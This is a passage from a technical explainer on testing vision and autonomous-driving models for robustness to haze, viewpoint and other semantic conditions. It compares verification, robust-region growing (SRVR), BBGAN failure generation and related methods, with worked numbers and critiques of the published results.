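2. Try the middle of the range, s = 0.5.
3. If the label is still right, continue with the upper half of the range. If it is wrong, continue with the lower half.
4. Keep halving until the remaining interval is narrower than 0.002.

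The search takes nine halvings per photograph, whereas a grid with the same precision would need about 500 evaluations. For one sign, the model's label was right at 0.5 but wrong at 0.75 and 0.625, and the search ended at 0.623. After repeating the search for every photograph, DeepCert can plot the share of photographs that the model still labels correctly at each strength.

The method is fast because it assumes that each label changes only once. If a label goes from right to wrong and back again, the search may find a later change and miss the first.

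### Testing strengths and verifying a whole range

DeepCert can also use formal verification, which gives a mathematical proof for every strength in a range instead of results for individual strengths. It passes the problem to Marabou, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. For haze, there are four requirements:

- The outputs are the ones that the network computes from the picture.
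- The haze strength lies between 0 and a chosen limit p.
- Every pixel follows the haze formula.
- At least one wrong label has an output as high as the correct label's, or higher.

A solution is a hazy version of the photograph that the network mislabels or, at best, scores as a tie between the correct label and another. If Marabou proves that no solution exists, the network labels the photograph correctly at every strength up to p. This works for haze because each pixel's value changes linearly with s, and these networks are piecewise linear.

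DeepCert can safely use the halving search here because if there is a failure anywhere up to one value of p, there is also one up to every larger value, even if the label switches back and forth as p increases.

Paterson and colleagues compared the two methods on 30 pictures of 70 km/h signs and two small networks, and both methods gave the same haze strength in every case. They repeated the comparison on 30 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one network, the methods gave different results for a picture of a truck. Testing had found the first wrong label at a strength of 0.365, but Marabou found one at 0.0723. The network labelled the truck "automobile" at 0.0723 and 0.15, "truck" again at 0.18 and 0.2, and "bird" at 0.365.

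The truck has a semantic trap along a single condition, although Paterson and colleagues don't use the term. The halving search missed it because the model gave the right label at 0.25, so the search never tested weaker haze. The trap covers roughly a tenth of the range, so a simple grid with steps of 0.05 would have hit it at 0.1 and 0.15. A tester would not have needed a proof to find this trap, but would need verification to rule out narrower ones.

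DeepCert's user guide, *Contextual Robustness*, says that this verification takes much longer than testing and recommends trying it on a subset of the pictures. The networks that Paterson and colleagues verified were the smallest in their study, and the one that mistook the truck classified only 49% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Each proof also covers only one photograph and one formula, so the network may still fail if real haze looks different.

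Verifying a range of camera angles is harder, because there is no simple formula for how each pixel changes as the camera moves. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates limits on everything a camera could see from a range of positions and orientations, for scenes made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also encloses all the images from such a range, and uses the result to certify an estimate of the camera's position and orientation. These enclosures usually include some images that no camera could take. If a classifier is right on every image in the enclosure, it is right over the whole range, but an image it gets wrong may not be a real view.

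### Switching models by condition

Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to recognise seven German speed-limit signs. On unaltered pictures, a convolutional network called 3A was the most accurate at 98.8%, followed by 3B, a second network of the same design, at 98.4%. Above a haze strength of about 0.7, 3B was more accurate than 3A. Among the four simpler networks, 2A was the most accurate on clear pictures, but its accuracy fell so quickly that others overtook it even in light haze.

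The best network also depended on the effect. 3B handled contrast changes better than 3A, and 2B was fairly robust to haze but poor at handling contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks did much better in most conditions, but the simpler networks beat them when blur exceeded 0.7.

Robustness to pixel attacks didn't predict robustness to haze. For one sign, network 1A gave a wrong answer after pixel changes of 0.002, while 1B withstood changes of up to about 0.006. But 1A tolerated a haze level of 0.623, compared with 0.525 for 1B. For another sign, both networks failed at pixel changes of 0.002, but 1A withstood twice as much haze as 1B.

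Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle with a haze sensor could switch between models where their accuracy curves cross. They didn't build such a system, and it would need a way to convert the sensor's reading into a strength on DeepCert's scale. Small errors near the crossing wouldn't matter much, since the two models are about equally accurate there. Haze combined with high contrast would be more of a problem, because the separate curves don't show which model is better under both.

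Switching to the model with the better average can also make some signs harder to recognise. In haze, 3B was more robust than 3A on 30 km/h signs but less robust on 70 km/h signs, several of which it misread even in light haze. A developer should therefore compare the curves for each class before choosing where to switch, especially if some mistakes are more dangerous than others.

### Reading a map

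A class can appear robust because it is the model's default answer. At full strength, haze turns every picture into a plain rectangle of the haze colour, which both convolutional networks label "50 km/h". Both therefore seemed almost immune to haze on 50 km/h signs. A network that always gave this answer would be right 18% of the time, since 750 of the 4,110 test pictures show that sign. A tester can detect default answers by recording the model's answer for a picture with no object in it.

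One object's map doesn't describe its whole class, so Hamdi and Ghanem also averaged their maps over ten objects per class. If a patch stays red in the average, many of the objects share it. If it still stays red after averaging over several networks too, the training data may be the cause.

But averaging can hide traps. Suppose ten chairs each have one trap, all in different places, and a network scores 0.05 inside a trap and 0.95 everywhere else. At any trapped point, nine chairs score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, so the average is 0.86. The average map would be blue throughout, even though the network fails on every chair from some angle. DeepCert's curves have the same limitation, since misclassifying one truck as an "automobile" in light haze hardly affects the accuracy over thousands of pictures.

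A tester can reveal these failures by plotting the lowest score of any object at each point alongside the average. In the example, the map of lowest scores would show all ten traps. With hundreds of objects, it might be red almost everywhere, so the share of objects that fail at each point would be more informative.

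## Measuring how far a model stays reliable around a starting point

A tester who can't produce a full map may only need to know how far a camera can move from its planned position before the model becomes unreliable. Hamdi and Ghanem find this range by putting a tiny box of conditions around a starting point, u₀, and enlarging it while the model's score stays high. With one condition, the box is an interval, such as azimuths from 120° to 165°. With two, it is a rectangle, and with n conditions, it has n lower bounds and n upper bounds.

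### Robust and failing regions

Hamdi and Ghanem call a box D a robust region if it contains u₀ and meets two requirements:

mean of f over D ≥ 1 − ε_m

variance of f over D ≤ ε_v

The tester chooses two small thresholds, ε_m for the mean score and ε_v for the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If ε_m is 0.1, the average score in the box must be at least 0.9. A small enough ε_v also rules out boxes that have a high average but contain a patch of failures. For example, a box with a score of 1 over 95% of its area and 0 over the rest has a mean of 0.95 and a variance of 0.0475, so it passes if ε_v is 0.05 and fails if ε_v is 0.01. The paper gives no values for either threshold.

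Mozumder and colleagues cite a stricter definition, which requires the model's output to stay the same for every picture and every change in a chosen set. A single failure is enough to reject the model, but the definition doesn't measure how far a condition can change before the model fails.

To find a failing region, the tester replaces f with 1 − f and starts at a point where the model fails. A score of 0.02 becomes 0.98, so the same program now grows a box in which the original score stays low. The mean of f in this box must be at most ε_m. The variance must still be at most ε_v, because f and 1 − f have the same variance. (The paper prints "at least" here, which contradicts its own rule.)

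The programs that grow the boxes minimise a different quantity that should lead to similar boxes. They never calculate this mean or variance, so a finished box may not meet the definition.

### Growing an interval along one condition

Maximising the area under the score curve over an interval from a to b favours wide intervals with high scores, but it can also extend the interval into regions where the model fails. Moving b outward a small distance adds f(b), the score at b, times that distance to the area. Softmax scores are always above zero, so every outward move increases the area. Hamdi and Ghanem prove that if the score is constant, however low, the interval grows without limit.

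Their "naive" method adds a penalty for size. It minimises this loss:

L = −∫ₐᵇ f(u) du + (λ/2)(b − a)²

The integral is the area under the curve, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program uses gradient descent. At each step it calculates how L would change if a bound moved, and then moves the bound a little in the direction that lowers L. The two derivatives are:

∂L/∂a = f(a) − λ(b − a)

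∂L/∂b = −f(b) + λ(b − a)

The upper bound moves outward as long as f(b) is greater than λ times the width. Hamdi and Ghanem set λ to 0.1, so an interval with a width of 5 keeps growing only if the score at its bounds is above 0.5. If the score is 1 everywhere, the interval stops at a width of 10, so a network that recognised an object from every side would get an interval of only 10°, assuming the program measures angles in degrees. This may be why the naive method usually found smaller regions than the other methods, and why it found different bounds when it started from different points in the same region.

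The outer-inner ratio method compares the scores inside the interval with those just outside it. It adds a narrow strip on each side, which extends the interval to A and B:

A = a − (α/2)(b − a)

B = b + (α/2)(b − a)

In a good interval, the area under the curve is large inside and small in the strips, so the program should minimise the ratio of the strips' area to the inner area. A standard technique turns this ratio into a difference, the strips' area minus λ times the inner area, where λ is now the best ratio that can be reached. Nobody knows this ratio in advance. For the black-box form, which needs only the model's scores, Hamdi and Ghanem simply set λ to 1:

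L = ∫_A^B f(u) du − 2∫ₐᵇ f(u) du

∂L/∂a = 2f(a) − (1 + α/2)f(A) − (α/2)f(B)

∂L/∂b = −2f(b) + (1 + α/2)f(B) + (α/2)f(A)

Each step therefore needs four scores. With the paper's boundary factor α of 0.05 and a score of 1 at all four points, ∂L/∂a is 2 − 1.025 − 0.025 = 0.95, and ∂L/∂b is −0.95. The program multiplies each derivative by the step size, 0.1, and subtracts the result from the corresponding bound. An interval from 120° to 140° widens to 119.905° to 140.095°. If all four scores stayed at 1, the interval would be 152° wider after the paper's 800 steps.

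If all four scores have some other value v, the derivative is 0.95v in size and the interval still grows. A low score at the bounds therefore slows the growth but does not by itself stop it. At a score of 0.1, the interval grows ten times more slowly than at a score of 1.

A sharp drop in the score to almost zero does stop the bound from moving outward. Suppose the score is 1 up to 150° and practically 0 beyond. When B passes 150°, the derivative for b becomes −1.975, and b moves outward by about 0.2° per step until it passes 150° too. The derivative is then 0.025, so b moves back by 0.0025° per step until it is below 150° again. The bound therefore hovers around 150°, where it should be.

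If the score beyond 150° is 0.1 instead of 0, the derivative is −0.0725 and b keeps moving outward, even though the model is failing there. The bound turns back only if the score is below about 0.026. With one condition, the error is small because 800 steps move the bound less than 6° into the failing range. With two conditions, the program also multiplies each step by the length of the box's other side. If that side is 50° long, the bound moves about a third of a degree per step and could cross a wide failing area.

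For a failing region, the program uses 1 − f, so the box stops expanding and shrinks back only where the model's score rises above about 0.97. A less confident network may never score that high, even on views it labels correctly.

Hamdi and Ghanem also derive a form that uses the slope of the score curve, f′, and so needs access to the network's gradients. They make the strips infinitely thin and introduce a factor β that sets how much the slope counts:

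∂L/∂a = (1 − β/2)f(a) + (β/2)((b − a)f′(a) − f(b))

∂L/∂b = −(1 − β/2)f(b) + (β/2)((b − a)f′(b) + f(a))

(The paper prints a plus sign before f(b) in the first line, but its own derivation gives a minus.) The purpose was to find better regions than those just "surrounded by near 0 values", but the paper sets β to 0.0009, so the slope hardly matters. Suppose an interval 100° wide has just grown across a trap, and b is on the far side, where the score is 0.2 and rises by 0.05 per degree. The slope should push b back, but the terms with β add up to only 0.0027, while the score contributes 0.2 in the other direction. Hamdi and Ghanem point out that as β approaches zero, the formula becomes the naive one without its penalty, and they proved that the box can grow forever under that version. In practice, the box probably stops growing when the score gets very close to zero or the 800 steps run out.

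### More conditions and the cost of a box

With several conditions, the area under the curve becomes a volume, and calculating it exactly would require scores from throughout the box. Hamdi and Ghanem estimate it from the scores at the box's corners. For an interval, the estimate is the width times the average of the scores at the two ends. For a rectangle, it is the area times the average of the four corner scores. A box with n conditions has 2^n corners. To move one bound, the program uses the scores of the corners on that side of the box. The black-box form also scores the 2^n corners of the larger outer box.

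The paper's general formula for the naive method has the wrong sign on the penalty, so it rewards large boxes, although the formula for two conditions is correct. Anyone implementing the black-box method also needs a boundary factor, α, that suits the number of conditions, n. When all corners have the same score, the method enlarges the box only if (1 + α)^n is less than 2. With α at 0.05, this holds for up to 14 conditions, but with 15 the box would shrink even around a model that made no mistakes.

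A corner estimate can also miss a trap inside the box. If the box grows at a similar rate on all sides, its corners move away from the starting point diagonally, and a trap directly to the left or right can end up inside without the program scoring any picture from it. Suppose the score is 0.95 everywhere in a 60° by 60° box except in a 20° by 20° trap, where it is 0.05. The corner estimate gives a mean of 0.95 and zero variance, but the true mean is 0.85. A tester can guard against this by scoring random points in the finished box. With 300 points, the chance that at least one lands in a trap filling 1% of the box is about 95%.

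With eight conditions, the black-box form scores 256 inner and 256 outer corners at each step. Over 800 steps, this comes to 409,600 evaluations, or about seven minutes at 1,000 pictures per second. A full grid with 180 steps per condition would take 1.1 × 10^18 evaluations. The saving is smaller compared with a coarse grid, and it disappears when there are few conditions:

| Conditions | One black-box run | Full grid with 10 steps per condition |
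|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 100 |
| 4 | 25,600 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 409,600 | 100 million |
| 20 | 1.7 billion | 10^20 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because a grid covers the whole condition space while a run describes only one region around one starting point. The time a run takes also doubles with each added condition, and at 20 conditions a single box would take 19 days.

Hamdi and Ghanem tested their methods on only two conditions, azimuth and elevation, because the results are easier to check and plot. With two conditions, one black-box run takes more evaluations than the full map, which needs roughly 4,000, so their experiments did not test the calculated advantage with many conditions.

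### The Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio

To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem combine the sizes of the boxes into one number, the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio (SRVR):

SRVR = average volume of the robust regions found / volume of the whole condition space

The average covers different starting points and different objects. In a space of 360° by 100°, a region of 60° by 50° takes up 8.3%. The results for the four networks, next to their error rates on ImageNet, were:

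| Network | Wrong top answer | Right label not in top five | SRVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 22.55% | 6.44% | 7.92% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 7.13% | 16.79% |
| VGG-11 | 30.98% | 11.37% | 9.72% |
| AlexNet | 43.45% | 20.91% | 8.87% |

Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that robustness doesn't necessarily depend on accuracy and that developers should measure it separately. InceptionV3 made the fewest errors on ImageNet but had the smallest regions, less than half the size of ResNet50's. But the other three networks rank in the same order on both measures, so the conclusion rests on one exception among four networks from 2012 to 2015.

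Keeping only objects that ResNet50 recognises could explain part of its lead, but not why InceptionV3 ranked below AlexNet, because the rule favours neither of those two.

The choice of starting points is a more serious weakness. By definition, the average should cover starting points from the whole condition space, but the experiment used the same four for every object. A network that fails at one of them may lose a quarter of its SRVR, even if it works well a few degrees away. Using 100 objects doesn't fully solve this, because the 3D models share a standard orientation, so each starting point shows all the chairs from the same side.

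The published figures are also averages over the naive method and both forms of the outer-inner ratio method, which often found different regions. Hamdi and Ghanem don't give separate results for each method or a margin of error. The gap between 7.92% and 8.87% could therefore be due to chance, though ResNet50's larger lead is less likely to be.

Missed traps probably don't explain InceptionV3's low SRVR. If the corners miss a trap, the box comes out too large. InceptionV3 had the most conspicuous traps, so a more careful method would probably have lowered its SRVR further.

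A network can also have a low SRVR because its robust area is split into separate regions, even when the total area is the same. Suppose one network has a single robust region covering 40% of the space, and starting points elsewhere yield no region. A random starting point lands in the region 40% of the time, so the SRVR is 40% of 40%, or 16%. If another network has two separate regions of 20% each, it is robust over the same share of the space, but each successful start finds a region half the size, so its SRVR is 8%. InceptionV3's maps had large confident areas with traps inside them, which fits the second case. Hamdi and Ghanem describe SRVR as showing how close a network comes to recognising the object throughout the space, but the total robust share, which they could have calculated from their existing maps, would measure this better.

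Which number matters depends on the use. For a camera on a fixed mount, the size of the region around its position matters. A drone that approaches objects from all sides needs a high total share.

Hamdi and Ghanem say that the value of SRVR isn't strict, because the tester chooses the condition space and the objects. They consider comparisons between networks much more informative, but these depend on the same choices. If the range ended at an elevation of 30°, traps at higher elevations would no longer count, and the ranking of the networks could change. The shape of the box also matters, because a rectangle fits badly into a robust region that runs diagonally across the map.

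### Later measures of the reliable range

Another way to measure the range is to find where failures begin. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, search for pairs of very similar inputs where the model handles one correctly and fails on the other. Their program, DeepJanus, changes the curves of handwritten digits or the bends of simulated roads, and favours pairs that differ from those already found. The "radius" is the average distance of these inputs from a simple reference, such as a digit in a computer font or a straight road.

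Riccio and Tonella trained the same digit classifier twice with different learning rates, which gave accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%. They also trained one version of a driving network on 30 varied roads and another on a single wavy road. In both cases, the better version had the larger radius. These results suggest that accuracy and robustness often improve together when only the training changes. They don't refute the result for InceptionV3, because SRVR compared different designs.

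Riccio and Tonella also asked whether the models should handle the inputs they failed on. People still recognised 69 of the 90 digits that the better classifier got wrong, so most of these were genuine errors. But the better driving network left its lane almost only on roads that broke American design guidelines, for example because their bends were too tight for the car's speed. A failure just outside the robust region is unimportant if the system will never encounter the input that causes it.

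*Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that the distance to the nearest failure can be misleading too. Two inputs equally far from a failure can differ in how likely they are to fail, because the regions where the model fails have different shapes. Suppose a camera's angle is normally distributed around its planned value with a standard deviation of 2°. If the model fails only beyond 4° on one side, it will fail about 2.3% of the time. If it fails beyond 4° on both sides, the rate is about 4.6%, although the nearest failure is no closer. Calculating this rate requires an estimate of how the camera's angle varies, which SRVR doesn't use.

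Some later methods give a guarantee for the whole range, so that no trap can go unnoticed. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) uses a "smoothed" classifier, which looks at an object from many random viewpoints around the chosen one and gives the most common answer. If the offsets have a standard deviation σ and the share of viewpoints with this answer is p, the answer stays the same for any shift of the chosen viewpoint up to

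σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 5° and a share of 90%, the range is 6.4°. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the original network can still fail at a particular angle within the range. Since the program estimates p from a sample, there is also a small chance that the range is too large. And it needs a 3D model of the object to produce the extra views, which a robot with a single camera picture doesn't have.

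A single distance is the same in every direction. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) instead certifies an ellipsoid, which can extend further in some directions than in others. Its extent in each direction is the standard deviation of the random changes in that direction multiplied by ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the smoothed classifier's scores for its top answer and the runner-up. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.05, the ellipsoid extends 1.46 standard deviations in each direction. That is 14.6 units where the standard deviation is 10 units, and 2.9 units where it is 2.

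For CLIP, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, calculate the share of a range over which the label stays the same, which is close to an SRVR for one condition. CLIP converts a picture and the text of each possible label into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The tester describes a change with two texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The program then moves the picture's embedding along a path from the first description towards the second, and leaves the parts that have nothing to do with either text unchanged. For any two labels, the difference in similarity along the path is

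m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where φ measures how far the change has gone and A, B and C are constants. The label can change only where m is zero for some pair of labels. The program solves for these points exactly, so it can't skip over a trap on the path. On a scale from 0 to 1, a picture of gyoza kept its label up to 0.77 as it became more triangular, and then became "samosa". When the change was from a normal photo to a "soft" one, the label switched to "dumplings" at 0.63.

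The guarantee covers the calculated path, but the embedding of a real photograph of triangular gyoza may lie elsewhere. Yang and colleagues therefore compared their results with paths fitted to sequences of real photographs. For changes of viewpoint, the two shares differed by 8.2 percentage points on average for cars and by 26.8 points for aircraft. The difference was zero in several other tests, but they caution that this can happen when the label never changes along the photographs' path, and the test then gives little evidence of whether the method finds the right boundary. They also used the model itself to order the photographs, which may make the agreement look better than it is.

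## Searching for failures when there are too many conditions to map

With eight conditions, a tester can't score every combination, and a box grown around one starting point describes only the area near that point. The tester can instead search the condition space for failures. The simplest search tries points at random, while others use earlier scores to choose where to look next. Some methods return a single failing point, and others try to describe all the failing points.

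### Random sampling

The number of random points a tester needs to find a failure depends on how much of the condition space fails. If the failing conditions fill 0.1% of the space, the tester needs about 3,000 points for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. This would take a month for the driving program, at 15 minutes per measurement. The failing share can shrink quickly as conditions are added. A failure that requires every condition to be in a particular tenth of its range fills 0.1% of a space with three conditions, but only a hundred-millionth of a space with eight.

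When failures are common, random sampling works well. Alcorn and colleagues showed Inception-v3 30 objects in random poses and got 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Unlike a targeted search, random sampling also gives a failure rate that is a fair estimate of the share of all conditions under which the model fails.

Random sampling is much less useful for testing a system that rarely fails. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck's planning software in simulations of another vehicle cutting in on a highway. They added random errors to the other vehicle's position as the truck perceived it. A simple driving model from academic research crashed in 40.1% of these simulations, but the commercial planner didn't crash once in 2,000. Its true crash rate under these errors could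 still be as high as 0.15%.

### Searching for the worst case

If a tester knows how the score changes with each condition, a program can follow the slope towards a failure. Alcorn and colleagues used this to find poses in which Inception-v3 gave a particular wrong label. They described a pose by three coordinates and three angles, and wrote each angle as a cosine and a sine so that 0° and 360° would count as the same. This makes nine numbers. Their program lowers a loss L, the negative logarithm of the wrong label's score. To estimate the slope for one number w, it renders two pictures with slightly different values:

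∂L/∂w ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

Here h is 0.001. The program then moves all nine numbers slightly in the direction that lowers L and repeats this 100 times. Each step needs 18 pictures, so a run needs 1,800, plus 300 random ones to find a good starting pose.

In the median case, 92% of these runs reached the chosen label, compared with 78% for random search. The targets were fairly easy because they were the 50 wrong labels that random sampling had produced most often for each object. Random search also seems to have used only one new picture per step, so it might have done as well with the same number of pictures.

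A differentiable renderer can calculate the slopes directly, but only 32% of the runs that used one reached the target. Its slopes were noisy and its pictures less realistic, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. Following a slope is also difficult because the score rises and falls many times as an object turns, so the program can get stuck in a shallow dip. Each run returns one pose and doesn't show how far the failing region around it extends.

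Bayesian optimisation searches the whole condition space. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the points scored so far. This model predicts the score at each untested point and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. One common rule is to subtract the uncertainty from the predicted score and test the point with the lowest result. Suppose the prediction is 0.4 ± 0.05 at point A and 0.5 ± 0.3 at point B. The results are 0.35 and 0.2, so the program tests B next, even though B has the higher predicted score.

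This method needs relatively few pictures, but its steps must run one at a time, and the calculations get slower as the points accumulate. Hamdi and colleagues therefore left it out of their driving and racing experiments.

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, compared Bayesian optimisation with a neural network that learns to choose difficult conditions. They tested AlexNet and ResNet34, both trained on renderings of 55 kinds of object. The search could vary nine conditions, such as light brightness and camera position. The network, which they call an examiner, picks one of 100 values for each condition in turn, which allows 10^18 combinations. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones, so the examiner can learn, for example, that a low camera is a problem only in bright light. When the tested model scores low on a combination, training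 makes the examiner more likely to repeat those choices.

Shu and colleagues used one object per class, the one that the tested network recognised best. These were the average scores for the correct class:

| Tested network | Search method | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Learned examiner | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
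| ResNet34 | Learned examiner | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

Bayesian optimisation had found lower scores than the learned examiner after 100 steps, but the examiner had found much lower scores by the end. The examiner learns from batches of 32 pictures, so it may have used more pictures per step.

The stated aim was to find the lowest score for each object and average these over all objects:

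W = average over objects of min_u f(u)

However, their procedure reports the score at the last step instead of the lowest so far, which is why AlexNet's average could rise from 64.0% to 65.9% in the first 100 steps. A tester who wants the worst case should save the lowest score from the whole search.

Shu and colleagues also checked whether the examiner could find a weakness they had planted. They trained ResNet34 without views from more than 30° above or below the horizontal, then let the examiner search for failures on a can. The misclassified pictures included two large groups, one seen from the top and one from the bottom. This confirms that the method can find a known weakness, but this one was easy to find because the missing views covered two-thirds of the range of elevations. Random sampling would have found it too.

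### Learning to generate failures

*SADA* aims for a description of all the failures. Hamdi and colleagues define the fooling distribution as covering every point where the score is at or below the failure threshold, and train a generator to draw points from it. They call the method BBGAN, for "black-box GAN", because it needs only the model's scores. It has five steps:

1. Draw points at random from the condition space. Hamdi and colleagues drew 20,000 for each class of object in the detection test, and 1,000 for each driving or racing task.
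2. Score the model at every point. For driving, this is the step that takes 250 hours.
3. Keep the 100 points with the lowest scores, as long as they count as failures.
4. Train a GAN on these 100 points. Its generator turns random numbers into a list of conditions instead of a picture.
5. Draw new points from the trained generator and score the model on them. The share that fails is the attack fooling rate (AFR).

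The GAN's second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a point u belongs to the 100 selected points, S, and didn't come from the generator G. The training objective is:

min_G max_D { E_{u∼S}[log D(u)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))] }

E stands for an average and z for the random numbers fed to the generator. Training adjusts D to tell the two kinds of point apart and G to make this harder, so the generated points should gradually come to resemble the selected ones. Training these networks takes little computation compared with running the simulations.

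Hamdi and colleagues then improve the generator by what they call boosting. They add some of the points it generates to the original pool, select the worst 100 again and train a second generator on them. In principle, they should add half as many points as the original pool contained. To save time, they apparently scored only a fifth of that number and added each point five times. For driving, this means 100 more measurements, or 25 hours.

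BBGAN's main weakness is that its GAN learns only from the 100 worst points. On average, 37.1% of the random detection pictures failed, or about 7,400 per class, so the GAN sees little more than 1% of the failures. Hamdi and colleagues argue that the generator would learn the whole fooling distribution if the selected set grew without limit, but they always kept it at 100, so drawing more random points makes the selection more extreme without making it more complete.

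### Fooling rates and what they revealed

Hamdi and colleagues compared BBGAN with several simpler methods. One was Gaussian process regression, which fits a model to all the scored points, predicts the scores of fresh random points and proposes those with the lowest predictions. The tested models date from around 2018, so the fooling rates are of historical interest:

| Method | Detection, 12 classes | Driving between two random places | Racing, track with 5 points |
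|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 45.7% | 48% | 16% |
| Gaussian process regression | 45.3% | 100% | 44% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 56.1% | not tested | not tested |
| BBGAN | 74.5% | 98% | 86% |
| Boosted BBGAN | 80.5% | 100% | 92% |

With the three driving conditions, regression reached 100% on all three driving tasks, so BBGAN could not improve on it. On race tracks with three movable points, regression (74%) beat BBGAN without boosting (42%). BBGAN outperformed regression when there were more conditions. On tracks with five points, its AFR was almost twice that of regression, and in the detection test with eight conditions, regression did no better than random sampling.

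The Bayesian result may understate how well that method finds failures, because Hamdi and colleagues didn't count the failures that the search itself found. Instead, they fitted a Gaussian mixture to the search's later points and drew new points from it.

The baseline is also uncertain. The random pictures in the comparison and the original pool were both sampled at random, so their failure rates should be about the same, but they were 45.7% and 37.1% respectively. With 3,000 pictures in the smaller sample, this difference is too large to be due to chance. BBGAN's lead is larger than the difference, so the ranking of the methods probably doesn't depend on which baseline is used.

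The averages combine classes with very different results. For aeroplanes, BBGAN reached 13.2%, hardly more than the 11.3% for random sampling, and boosting raised BBGAN's rate to 33%. For trucks, boosting raised the rate from 90.8% to 100%. But boosting lowered the rate in five of the twelve classes, including cars and boats.

The search can also miss failures that random sampling finds easily. In a follow-up test with four conditions, Hamdi and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of five vehicle models. For one detailed motorbike, the failure rate rose from 10.4% with random angles to 90.8% with generated ones. For another, it rose only from 13.2% to 16.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

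Hamdi and colleagues then looked for patterns in the failures. YOLOv3 often failed when the camera pointed down at an object from the front or rear, and when the lamp was at an angle that caused strong reflections. The object's colour mattered little, although the generator tended to produce colours close to the background. The racing drone failed on sharp turns. Tracks with only three points can't have very sharp turns, so the generator put the gates close together instead, which made the drone more likely to hit them.

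The camera's height and pitch affected the driving program far more than the weather did, so an engineer could train the program with several camera positions. But the boosted generator's output is poor evidence that weather doesn't matter, because the points it produced on the one-curve task were almost identical. The 1,000 random measurements are more informative because a tester can use them to compare failure rates across weather types.

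### What a fooling rate leaves out

AFR doesn't measure how often the model will fail in use, or how many of its blind spots the search has found. Suppose a detector fails on every picture taken from directly overhead, which is one in 10,000, and on every picture taken in the dark, which is one in ten. A generator that proposes only overhead views would have an AFR of 100%, although nearly all the failures in use would happen in the dark.

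A generator can even achieve 100% by repeating a single failure, a common fault of GANs known as mode collapse. Hamdi and colleagues checked for this in four ways:

- They compared generated points with the nearest points in the training set.
- They plotted the distribution of the generated points.
- They made sure that the average standard deviation of the conditions wasn't zero.
- They looked at the resulting pictures and race tracks.

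The first check shows whether the generator copies its training data, but a generator that produces one new failure repeatedly would still pass. The third is more relevant but very easy to pass. All conditions run from −1 to 1, so evenly spread points have a standard deviation of about 0.58. For detection, the standard deviation was 0.119 for BBGAN and 0.100 after boosting. For driving with one curve, boosted BBGAN had an AFR of 100% and a standard deviation of 0.001, which isn't zero but means that the generator proposed practically the same camera position and weather every time.

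A narrow spread is a shortcoming when the model also fails elsewhere, as it did here. On the same task, the points from Gaussian process regression also failed 100% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.268. When the car had to drive between two random places, the standard deviation was 0.700 for regression and 0.058 for boosted BBGAN. Nearly half of the random measurements on that task were failures, so BBGAN described only a small part of the failing conditions. Boosting may have made this worse, because the program enters each new point five times, and the worst 100 points can therefore include as few as 20 different ones.

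In the detection test, repeating a set of conditions is somewhat more informative, because the program picks a random shape from the class for each picture. If YOLOv3 fails nearly every time, the problem affects most of the shapes in that class.

*SADA* does report the spread, but only in its supplement. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes variety in its evaluation, measuring the failure rate, how closely the generated failures match the most common real ones (density), and how much of the full range of failures they include (coverage). Density and coverage require a reference set of failures, which a tester can get from random sampling if failures are common enough.

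Warner and colleagues show how far these measures can diverge. They used two search methods on the truck planner that had survived 2,000 random simulations. Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a program to add position errors that cause a crash and rewards it for choosing likely errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) repeatedly trains a diffusion model on the errors that brought the vehicles closest together. After each method had used 1,000 training simulations, 94.6% of AST's test runs ended in a crash, compared with only 3.1% of DiFS's.

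AST is about 30 times better than DiFS by AFR alone. It also cost 2 cents of computing per crash, compared with 52 cents for DiFS. But Warner and colleagues found that AST tended to repeat one pattern of errors, while the failures from DiFS were more varied and much more likely under their model of the sensor. AST's failure rate also depended heavily on its settings. With the same planner, it was 96% at one learning rate and 3% at another about three times as high. A low AFR may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was badly tuned.

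Some failures don't reveal a weakness in the system being tested. In four of the nine crashes that DiFS caused, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so Warner and colleagues attribute only the other five to the planner. *ScenePilot* (2026) argues that testers should look for scenarios that are physically survivable but that the driving system can't handle. Otherwise, a search can raise its AFR by making crashes inevitable.

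An AFR can be converted into a probability of failure if the tester knows how likely each point is, both in use, p(u), and in the search, q(u). Importance sampling weights every failure by the ratio of the two:

P(failure) ≈ (1/M) × sum of p(u)/q(u) over the failing points

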